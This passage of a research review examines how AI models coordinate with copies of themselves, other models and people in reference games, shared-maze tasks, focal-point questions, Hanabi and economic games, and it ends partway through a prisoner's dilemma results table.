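Zeng and colleagues tested whether the prompt, the reasoning setting or the use of identical models mattered. They ran each variation at most twice. The word counts for the games with a simpler prompt or more reasoning are all whole numbers, which suggests that each count comes from a single game.

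| AI pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up (18 pairs) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Simpler prompt | 100% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 directing Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 71% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro directing GPT-5.2 | 83% | 83% | 75% | 50% |
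| GPT-5.2 directing Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 directing GPT-5.2 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 63% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that more reasoning doesn't produce common ground, because accuracy never rose steadily. But a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right can hardly improve. With reasoning turned on, the pairs finished with 11 or 12 right, compared with an average of about nine in the original set-up. There were too few games to be sure, but the reasoning setting may partly explain why the tangram pairs did better. The simpler prompt didn't prevent the decline.

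GPT-5.2 pairs were highly accurate in the later rerun of the basket game, which corrected the set-up, so neither the model nor the long sequence makes a decline inevitable. No one has tested how swapping roles or forbidding replies affects AI pairs in this game.

The results for pairs of different models are harder to interpret. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got only a quarter to a third of the baskets right in the first round, before they had any shared history they could misuse. The two models may have described baskets in incompatible ways, or Claude may have struggled with the game itself. Testing pairs of Claude copies would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test any.

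### Mazes that neither partner can see whole

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) do include those baselines in *The Collaboration Gap*. They tested 32 models alone and paired with copies of themselves, and also paired some of them with other models. Two agents each get a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together show every cell. The agents can chat however they like, but they must agree on each move and have 50 turns to reach the goal.

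The researchers gave each model both half-maps to measure what it could do alone. Nearly every model did better this way than when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies of it solved only 1% of them together. The comparison slightly favours working alone, because a lone model could also review its route before submitting it. The gap nearly disappeared for the strongest model, GPT-5. Two copies of it solved 97% of the mazes, and the remaining failures came from the scoring program misreading their answers.

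Copies of the same model can also use conflicting conventions. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave coordinates as row then column and the second as column then row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either order, so the conflict went undetected at first.

The next table gives the percentage of mazes that pairs from four models solved, averaged over which model spoke first.

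| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 29 | 48 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 23 | 65 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 65 | 64 | 75 |
| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 70 | 75 | 82 |

If these models had incompatible habits, pairs of different models should score below the average of what each model scores with a copy of itself. None of the six combinations did. For example, Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 solved 59% of the mazes together, while the average for the two models with their own copies was 52.5%. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign of the large shortfall that people and GPT-5 had with tangrams.

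A model's score with a copy of itself can also fail to predict how well it will do with other partners. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each solved 23% of the mazes with a copy, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude solved 65% and GPT-4.1 solved 48%. Claude copies sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm the last move. They also sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't follow, so their 23% is probably too low.

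Davidson and colleagues give an example of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini, that made less progress towards the goal together than either did with a copy of itself. But the mixed pair reached the goal more often, in 7% or 10% of the mazes depending on which model started, compared with 4% and 1% for the pairs of copies. So the two models count as a mismatch only if partial progress is given credit.

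Success depended heavily on the opening message. When OpenAI's o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, they solved 52% of the mazes if o3 sent the first message and 31% if GPT-4.1-mini did. In its opening message, o3 explained how it would write coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but not its coordinates, and when GPT-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly copied its vaguer style. Results also improved substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and another GPT-4.1-mini then took over.

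Across 53 combinations of models, those that did more to establish a shared map also got further (a correlation of 0.69). Clark and Brennan's account of grounding predicts this, though stronger models may simply be better at both. The experiment tested models only with other models, so it doesn't show which ones can work with a person.

### Narrowing the gap with shorter messages

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) replaced free conversation in the maze game with very short messages. In one version, each agent sends only the move it rates highest. In another, it sends a probability for each possible move.

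They use a simpler problem to show what agents lose by sending only their preferred action. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose yes or no. Alice's first clue makes yes 70% likely. Bob's clue either raises this to 85% or lowers it to 55%. He favours yes in both cases, so if he sends only his choice, Alice can't tell which clue he had. She has a second clue, which may reduce the 55% to 45% and make no the better answer, but she needs to know Bob's number to work this out. In this problem, partners who exchange only their choices settle on the less likely answer a quarter of the time.

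Exchanging probabilities helps only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, including GPT-5, reported probabilities were no more useful than preferred moves. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each report, taking the previous speaker's probabilities into account. After four rounds of messages, pairs using the corrected probabilities solved at least twice as many mazes as pairs using the original ones.

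Part of this gain has little to do with coordination. Every maze runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. The researchers also tried a crude rule that replaced a model's answer with even odds on down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. GPT-5.4-nano did about as well with this rule as with the trained correction, while GPT-5 did slightly better with the correction.

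Sending more information could lower the success rate. When GPT-5.4-nano received its partner's full response instead of a few numbers, it solved almost none of the mazes, although it could solve more than 85% when it saw the whole map. With a fixed format, the partners don't have to agree on how to describe the maze. That is useful between AI agents, but a person who describes a problem in ordinary language won't use the format.

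### Coordinating without talking

Suppose two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 without talking, and win a prize only if they choose the same one. They often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points because they stand out to both players.

The coordination index measures how often players in a group would match. If *n* players answer a question and *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the numbers choosing each option, the index is

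[*m*<sub>1</sub>(*m*<sub>1</sub> − 1) + *m*<sub>2</sub>(*m*<sub>2</sub> − 1) + …] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

For example, if five of ten people choose 1, three choose 50 and two choose 100, the index is (20 + 6 + 2) / 90, or about 0.31. If nine of ten AI systems choose 100 and the other chooses 1, their index is 72 / 90 = 0.80. But a person and an AI drawn at random would match only 23% of the time, since (5 × 1 + 2 × 9) / 100 = 0.23.

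If nine of the AI systems had chosen 1 and the other had chosen 100, their index would still be 0.80, but a person and an AI would match 47% of the time. The index depends only on how much the AI systems agree with each other, while success with people also depends on which answer the systems choose.

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instruction was simply to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. The models' lead shrank when the instruction was to guess another player's choice or try to match it. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

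People often relied on cultural or personal associations, while the models tended to favour options that were central or held a particular position in the list. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Another player who saw the options in a different order would have had no reason to choose the same one.

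Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their index to or above the human level on both sets of questions. Asking for the option that stood out most to humans had little effect. The index measures agreement among models, so a higher index doesn't by itself show that they would match people more often.

Aharon and colleagues tested models more directly against people's choices by matching them with students' recorded decisions in a bargaining game. The two players separately decide who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, that player earns the disk's value, and if they don't, both lose a fifth of it. With the basic prompt, the students averaged 32 points when matched with GPT-oss-120B and 19 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B, while each model earned about 28.5. The larger model played much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearest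 player. That rule requires no cultural knowledge, because distances on the board are available to both people and models.

### Choosing the same answer and choosing different ones

Agreement is useful only when a task rewards it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to name things such as a letter or a city. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In the others, players had to either match another player's answer or give a different one.

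| Goal | Two people gave the same answer | Two copies gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 31% | 72% |
| Differ | 3.5% | 27% |

Copies were therefore much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Two players choosing at random from *k* answers match 1/*k* of the time, so when trying to differ, people did about as well as if they were choosing at random from 29 answers, and copies about as well as if they were choosing from fewer than four.

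The copies agreed more when matching earned a reward and less when differing did, so similarity doesn't explain everything. But even when neither was rewarded, all 16 models agreed with their copies more often than people agreed with each other. Models that agreed more in that condition also tended to agree more in the other two. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

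Models were better at giving different answers when the researchers told them to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random. Raising the setting that makes their output more random also helped, but it made them worse at matching. No setting made the models as good as people at avoiding each other's answers.

Reacting in the same way can also cause trouble when players act repeatedly. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't talk or see each other's numbers. Suppose three players each submit 10, the target is 60, and they learn that their total is 30 too low. If each adds 30, the total becomes 120, which is 60 too high. They would hit the target if each added 10, or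 if one added 30 and the others kept their numbers at 10.

On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error each round, and AI groups corrected about 139%. In groups of 10 to 17 people, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game, which made the total easier for everyone else to adjust. No AI player did this. When players learned the exact size of the error, groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average, while groups of copies needed between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and prompt.

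However, the small AI groups were faster than the human ones when the feedback was only "too high" or "too low". Groups that combined different models still changed their numbers too often, so having identical players doesn't fully explain the problem. Most of the models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also older than those in the tangram and basket games.

### When agreement shows skill

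High agreement in a matching task is weak evidence of skill, because two players who always gave the same answer would match every time without considering each other, and would fail whenever the task required different answers. Ballestero and colleagues' copies, however, changed their answers to suit the goal. Telling them that the other player was "another person" or an identical copy had little effect on their results, even though the models discussed the difference in their reasoning. They seem to have adapted more to the rules of the game than to the partner, but this isn't certain, because the best answer may sometimes be the same for both kinds of partner.

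In a matching game with several rounds, researchers can check whether a pair develops shared wording of its own. Wang and colleagues compared real pairs with artificial ones. Between GPT-5 copies, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. Between people, about a fifth of turns did in real pairs, and very few did in artificial ones. This suggests that the GPT-5 copies shared wording because they were similar, but the comparison didn't measure how well pairs did at the game.

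A more direct test would replace one of Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 copies halfway through the tangram game with a copy that had learned the same figures in a different game. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the original partners had probably learned to describe and recognise the figures in ways that would work with any copy. If accuracy fell, they had built a convention of their own. Researchers could run the same test on human pairs for comparison.

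Success in the maze game is better evidence of skill, because even partners with similar habits have to exchange information to fill in the missing half of the map and notice when they disagree. GPT-5's success also didn't depend only on having a partner like itself. With the much weaker GPT-5-nano, it solved 65% of the mazes when it went first and 51% when it went second, while GPT-5-nano paired with itself solved only 5%.

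A model that communicates well with other models may miss signals that people use. In the card game Hanabi, people sometimes give a hint about one card to get their partner to play another. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) found that agents playing with copies of themselves rarely do this.

The tangram and basket experiments each paired people with only one model. They show that a model can do well with copies of itself and badly with people, but not whether models that do better with their copies also tend to do better with people. To find out, researchers would have to give several models the same task, pair each with its copies, with other models and with people, and test whether its scores with copies or with other models better predict its scores with people.

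## How much partners read beyond the literal message

A low score can show that two partners failed to coordinate, but not which signals one of them missed. Researchers can measure some of those signals in the card game Hanabi because its rules fix the literal meaning of each message.

### What a hint means in Hanabi

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so each can see the partner's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they add, up to 25.

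On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points to all the matching cards in the partner's hand. The pair starts with eight hints and can get more, mainly by discarding. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on a stack, the pair loses one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game with a score of zero.

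Suppose a player points to one card and says it is red. The literal message doesn't include the card's number. But hints are scarce and the player could have given a different one, so the partner may reasonably guess that the red card is ready to play. Experienced players rely heavily on conventions like this.

Nolan Bard and colleagues proposed the game Hanabi as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). Their teams of learning agents that had trained separately scored barely above zero.

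### Measuring the convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much less often plays fail than they would if hints meant only what they literally say. Before each play, they calculate the chance that the chosen card won't fit, using only the hints so far and the cards the player can see. This is the play's literal risk. Over many plays,

convention gap = average literal risk − share of plays that failed

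In their example, hints have narrowed a player's card down to red or blue, and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile.

| Card | Copies in the deck | Copies in sight | Copies left | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
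| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The card could be any of eight copies, and five of them don't fit, so the literal risk is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made many plays with this risk and only 10% failed, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

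Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages out to zero over many games if three conditions hold. The shuffle must be fair, the player must go only by what the game has shown them, and the partner's choices may depend on the hidden cards only through the literal result of those choices, such as which cards a hint points to.

To see why the last condition matters, imagine a partner who picks one of the player's five cards at random, then tosses a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its number. If two of the five cards are red, the chance of a red hint is 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5. That chance is the same for every hand with red cards in those two positions, playable or not. The hint rules out hands that don't match it but gives the player no reason to favour one matching hand over another. The literal risk therefore equals the true chance of failure, whichever card the player chooses.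 In about two million simulated plays with such partners, the gap was −0.01 points.

If the shuffle is fair and players have no outside information, a gap that consistently differs from zero shows that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. It doesn't prove that the two share a convention, because a partner who just prefers to point at playable cards also produces a gap. In one simulation, a program that always played the newest card its partner had just pointed to had a gap of 15.5 points with such a partner.

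### Human pairs, mixed pairs and AI pairs

| Who played the cards | Plays | Literal risk | Failed | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

These games come from different sources, so partner type is not the only cause of the differences between rows. The human pairs played on hanab.live, a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap. The mixed pairs come from a 2017 experiment in which two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. Weighting all participants equally lowers the gap slightly, to 14.6 points. The AI pairs are simple rule-based programs playing simulated games, and none of these programs were partners in the 2017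 experiment.

The AI pairs' figure is also weak evidence of what their hints conveyed. In 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, and such plays have a gap of zero whatever the partner meant. On plays with some literal risk, the gap was 45.2 points for human pairs, 25.2 for people with an AI and −3.5 for AI pairs. The negative figure comes from a program called Flawed, which plays any card with at least a 25% chance of fitting.

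People in human pairs did more than pick the safest-looking card or play whatever their partner had last pointed to. The cards they played had a higher literal risk than the safest-looking cards in their hands (31.4% against 27.1%) but failed much less often (5.3% against 15.6%). The cards their partner had last pointed to would have failed 26.7% of the time.

The contrast is sharpest for cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, these cards had a literal risk of 68.5% but failed only 22.3% of the time. When people played such cards with an AI partner, the literal risk was 72.2% and 84.3% failed. A likely reason is that the AI partners tended to point at playable cards, so the cards they left out were less likely to be playable than the literal calculation assumes.

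### Three AI partners and the same literal risk

The 2017 experiment gives a fairer comparison between partners because it randomly assigned one of three AI agents, Outer, Intentional or Full, to each game. Outer gives hints that add information the person lacks. Intentional predicts how the person will respond to each hint and rejects hints likely to cause a bad play. Full chooses hints in the same way and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

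| AI partner | Literal risk of people's plays | Failed | Convention gap (points) | Hinted cards that were playable | Failed when played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 57% | 8% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 59% | 8% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 44% | 31% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents, but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Outer and Full had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full, so the difference doesn't come from which people played with which agent.

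Taken literally, Outer's hints ruled out an average of 39% of the remaining possibilities across the person's hand, slightly more than the other agents' hints (about 36%), but they ruled out less about the cards they pointed to. People seem to have treated hints as suggestions to play, which was often a mistake with Outer.

A simple rule could explain much of people's success with Full. If they had always played the card Full had most recently pointed to, they would have failed 17.2% of the time, not much above their actual rate of 14.4%. In human pairs, the same rule would have failed five times as often as people did. So an AI partner can gain a lot by choosing hints that people will interpret correctly, but these games don't show that Full shared the more elaborate conventions that human pairs use.

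A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better cooperation. People's gap was larger with Full than with Intentional, but pairs with Intentional had the highest average score, 12.1 points. Full's gap on its own plays was 16.9 points, which suggests that people's hints to it also carried extra meaning, but 15.4% of those plays failed. Intentional almost never took a risk, and its plays almost never failed.

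How well the mixed pairs seem to have done depends largely on the size of the penalty for a third mistake. They averaged 7.2 points across the three agents, compared with 10.7 for AI pairs, but 57% of the mixed pairs' games scored zero because they lost all three lives. Counting the cards successfully played before that, mixed pairs averaged 12.1 and AI pairs 11.7.

### Agents trained to read more into a hint

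AI agents trained by a method called Off-Belief Learning can read beyond the literal message, even though the gap for rule-based programs is near zero. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) to control which conventions agents form. Ordinary self-play can produce arbitrary codes, such as a red hint meaning "play the second card".

A level 1 agent learns to interpret earlier moves as if a random player had made them. It therefore learns almost nothing from a hint beyond the literal content, which prevents arbitrary codes from developing. But it still learns to give useful hints, often about playable cards. A level 2 agent learns to interpret moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, so it can infer that a hinted card is more likely to be playable. Each higher level does the same with the level below it.

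Fukushima and colleagues had agents from each of five levels play 1,000 games with copies of themselves.

| Level | Literal risk | Failed | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher-level agents played riskier-looking cards than level 1 agents, yet failed less often. The training method controls how much an agent can read into a hint, so this result supports the idea that the gap reflects such reading. It also shows that AI pairs can have a gap almost as large as human pairs do, without learning from human games.

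Fukushima and Tim Puphal's follow-up, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, traces three-quarters of the level 5 gap to the habit of playing a card immediately after a colour hint. These plays had a literal risk of 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed. When the researchers blocked the habit, the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. The drop was fairly small because the agents often played the same card a turn later. Forbidding them to play any card they knew only by colour lowered the score by 5.8 points.

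The habit lowered scores when a partner didn't share it. Pairs of level 1 agents averaged 21.1 points and pairs of level 5 agents 24.2, but a level 1 agent and a level 5 agent together averaged only 19.3, about 3.3 points below the average of the two same-level pairs. The level 5 agent's plays failed 13.3% of the time after a colour hint from the level 1 agent. It apparently kept treating colour hints as instructions to play, although its partner didn't always use them that way. Agents at levels 2 to 5 worked together much better, probably because their conventions largely build on one another.

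### Conventions that players bring with them

Human pairs had a larger gap between literal risk and actual failure rate than level 5 agents, even though the agents scored higher, averaging 24.2 points against 18.5. The two gaps were similar in most common situations. The biggest difference came from hints about one card that were meant to make the partner play another, which hanab.live players call a finesse. The follow-up found 193 cases in which a person played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about a different card. These plays had a literal risk of 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Level 5 agents made few such plays, and their gap on them was only about 6 percentage points.

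Players didn't need much shared history to coordinate like this. Pairs with only one game together in the collection, whose members each appeared in at most two games, still had a gap of 22.1 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. Most of the coordination therefore seems to come from conventions that players learned from the community rather than from conceptual pacts between partners. An AI could in principle learn these conventions before meeting a partner.

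### Human proxies and language models

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies to test agents against these conventions. They trained networks to imitate more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from the choices people would make.

| Partner of the human proxies | Average score, two players |
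|---|---|
| Human proxies | 22.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.0 |
| Agent trained with an imitator of a small set of human games | 19.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the written conventions | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 |

The Off-Belief Learning agent did best among the methods tested, although it was trained without any human games. Conventions that build on the literal meaning of hints may be easier to share with people than those agents develop in ordinary self-play.

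But proxies can lose the conventions that set people apart. The follow-up's own imitator, trained on 1,700 human games, learned to play a card after a colour hint roughly as well as level 5 agents did. After a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies learned from far more games and had further training, so they may have kept more of these conventions. Without tests with people, it isn't clear how far the Off-Belief Learning agent's score of 21 would carry over to them.

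In two-player games, written conventions nearly doubled the average score of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, but at least half of its games still ended with zero points. In three-player games, it averaged about 14 points with or without the conventions. It played only 100 games in each test, while the other agents played 1,000.

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, each in teams with copies of itself. The best averaged between 15 and 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2, but this can't be compared with its 5.4 alongside the proxies, because teams in this study kept their points after losing all their lives. When one copy of Grok-3-mini joined teams of the weaker o4-mini, the mixed teams scored higher than all-o4-mini teams and lower than all-Grok-3-mini teams,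 so there was no sign of the kind of mismatch that hurt the level 1 and level 5 agents.

Fukushima and colleagues also paired newer models with a rewritten version of Full, for 50 games each. With GPT-5.4 as the partner, Full had a gap of 24.7 points on its own plays, so GPT-5.4's choices evidently conveyed more than their literal content. But 152 of the 158 cards that GPT-5.4 itself played were certain to fit. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, when not prompted to reason step by step, played 56 uncertain cards. These failed 77% of the time, close to their literal risk of 72%, so there is no sign that the model read anything extra into Full's hints.

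The evidence is tentative, since most games stopped after 30 rounds and nobody checked the rewritten Full against the original. Still, a model can give hints that its partner interprets well, yet not act on such hints when it receives them. A person playing with a model as cautious as GPT-5.4 would probably have to give a second hint about many cards that another person would have played after the first.

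### Which partner people prefer

In 2021, a team led by Ho Chit Siu found that people preferred a rule-based Hanabi partner to one trained by reinforcement learning, although they scored about the same with both. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) points out that designers of rule-based agents often build in human conventions. This may have made the rule-based partner in Siu's study easier to understand.

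*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. The score a person and an agent reached together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it worked with other AI agents, and how often it made moves that were clearly good or bad given what it knew, such as discarding a card it knew to be playable. A person is likely to see such a discard as a blunder, even if the agent had a hidden reason for it.

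A questionnaire can measure some of what the score misses. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents one scale for how cooperative a partner seems and another for how much the two feel like a team. Both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones in three studies with 409 people in total, one of which used a cooperative card game. Fukushima and colleagues collected no ratings, so it is still unknown whether people prefer the AI partners whose hints they read most successfully.

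## Whether people respond to the partner's label or its behaviour

In the Hanabi experiment, people's plays failed more than twice as often with one AI agent as with another, so an AI partner's behaviour matters. But replacing a human partner with an AI can also change what researchers tell people about their partner and what people believe about it. People might do worse with an AI because its descriptions confuse them, or because they expect little from a machine and try less hard.

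Separating the partner's label from its behaviour takes four groups:

| Who actually replies | Label: person | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A | B |
| An AI | C | D |

An experiment can measure the effect of the label by comparing people whose partners behave the same way but are labelled differently, as human or AI. It can measure the effect of behaviour by keeping the label the same and varying how the partner behaves. If everyone is told the truth about their partner, the label and the behaviour change together, so either could explain the results.

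The label can also change the partner's behaviour, since someone who writes curtly to a supposed AI may get different replies. Researchers can prevent this by scripting the replies, although a scripted partner is less realistic.

Researchers can choose a partner's label but can't directly control whether people believe it. Suppose the label "AI" raises the share of people who believe they have an AI partner from 20% to 90%, and lowers the average score by 7 points. If the label affects scores only through belief, then believing the partner is an AI lowers scores by an average of 7 / 0.7 = 10 points. Comparing people who guessed "AI" with people who guessed "person" is less reliable, because a pair that did badly may have decided afterwards that the partner was an AI.

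### What people assume a machine can understand

*The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) describes a partner model as a speaker's beliefs about how well their partner can communicate. At the start of a conversation, people rely on a general model based on similar partners they have met and on early cues, such as the partner's voice. Earlier work suggests that people see computers as basic partners that may easily misunderstand, and so choose simpler words and grammar.

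Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, tested the effect of the label while keeping the partner's behaviour the same. In five experiments, people took turns with a partner, choosing the picture that matched the partner's description and then naming a picture themselves. The researchers told them that the partner was either a person or a computer, but all the replies came from a script. People tended to reuse the partner's word for a picture in both cases. They did so more when they were told the partner was a computer, and more when that computer was presented as less capable.

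If people reuse a computer's words more than a person's, recognising GPT-5 as an AI should have raised lexical overlap in the tangram game, yet overlap was lower than in human pairs. The label is therefore less likely to explain the low overlap. However, a picture's name is much easier to repeat than a long list of triangles, so people may have had little chance to show this tendency to reuse a computer's words.

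The partner's label doesn't always change people's wording. *What's in an accent?* (2019) reports a spoken game in which people's choice of words did not depend on whether their partner was a human or a computer. The game may have been so easy that people expected either partner to understand them, and the computer's humanlike voice may have led them to treat it much like a person.

The effect of a label can change as computers improve. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, studied instructions like "give me the folder on the right", which are ambiguous when the speaker and listener face each other across a table. In a 2011 experiment by Duran and colleagues, people were more likely to take the speaker's point of view if they thought the speaker was a computer. In two experiments, Loy and Demberg found that people were less likely to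 do so. In a third, people kept to their own point of view more with a computer that seemed modern than with one that seemed outdated.

They suggest that people once made allowances for computers but now expect computers to do more of the adjusting. The third experiment supports this more directly than the contrast with the 2011 results, which could also reflect other differences between the studies. Either way, label effects measured with the computers of 2011 may not apply to current AI models.

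People also revise their beliefs about a partner during a task. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* by Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), people took turns naming objects with a speech agent whose recorded utterances were either fluent or began with "uh" or "um". Before the task, people rated the two agents about equally competent and dependable. Afterwards, their ratings of the fluent agent had fallen, but their ratings of the hesitant one had not. It was unclear whether the hesitations changed people's own wording.

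When a larger version of an object was also on the grid, people usually added "small" to the object's name. They did this about as often when only they could see the larger object as when the agent could see it too. So even people who think about what a machine understands may describe things from their own point of view.

### A label on one member of a group

A label can also affect how willing people are to cooperate. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied this in a public goods game with 236 people. Groups of three people and one simple program played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players.

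If everyone gives all their tokens, each player ends the round with 150. But a player gets back only 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 tokens for each token they give, so anyone can earn more by giving less.

The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was a person and others that it was an AI. Under each label, the player was actually a program that followed one of three fixed strategies: giving everything, matching the group's average from the previous round, or giving nothing. Players saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell who had given what.

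Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 under both labels. The estimated average was 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label (90% confidence interval, 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher).

An experiment may find no statistically significant difference only because it was too small to detect one, so Mutzner and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference above a chosen size. They chose 5 tokens, and the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction. They had not planned this test. Five tokens is about a quarter of a standard deviation in people's average contributions, so a small effect could still exist. The confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because the analysis treats the three people in a group as independent even though they reacted to each other for ten rounds.

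The experiment provides much weaker evidence that people responded to behaviour instead. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, but the other people's contributions weren't randomly assigned. The researchers randomly assigned the program's strategy, and contributions were similar with all three strategies. A program that gives everything adds 100 more tokens to the pot each round than one that gives nothing, which is worth 37.5 tokens to each player. If people barely reacted to that difference, it isn't surprising that they didn't react to a label.

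Mutzner and colleagues argue that the label had little effect because players saw only the total and most of each group was human. They cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Of the 236 people, 44 doubted their group was as described, but excluding them did not change the conclusion. A label might matter more in a matching game, where people talk to one partner and see all of its replies.

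### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Playing Against the Machine* by Anwar and Georgalos (2026), 234 people played a two-player game with either GPT-5.2 or another person, and knew which they were playing with. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the player's points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
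|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Player defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. But each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player first defects, and then always defects. A player who keeps cooperating earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points, while one who always defects earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Cooperating therefore earns more if players expect it from each other, and talking can help create that expectation.

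Everyone played seven games. The model started each game with no memory of the previous ones.

| Partner | When they could chat | People | How often people cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 84% |
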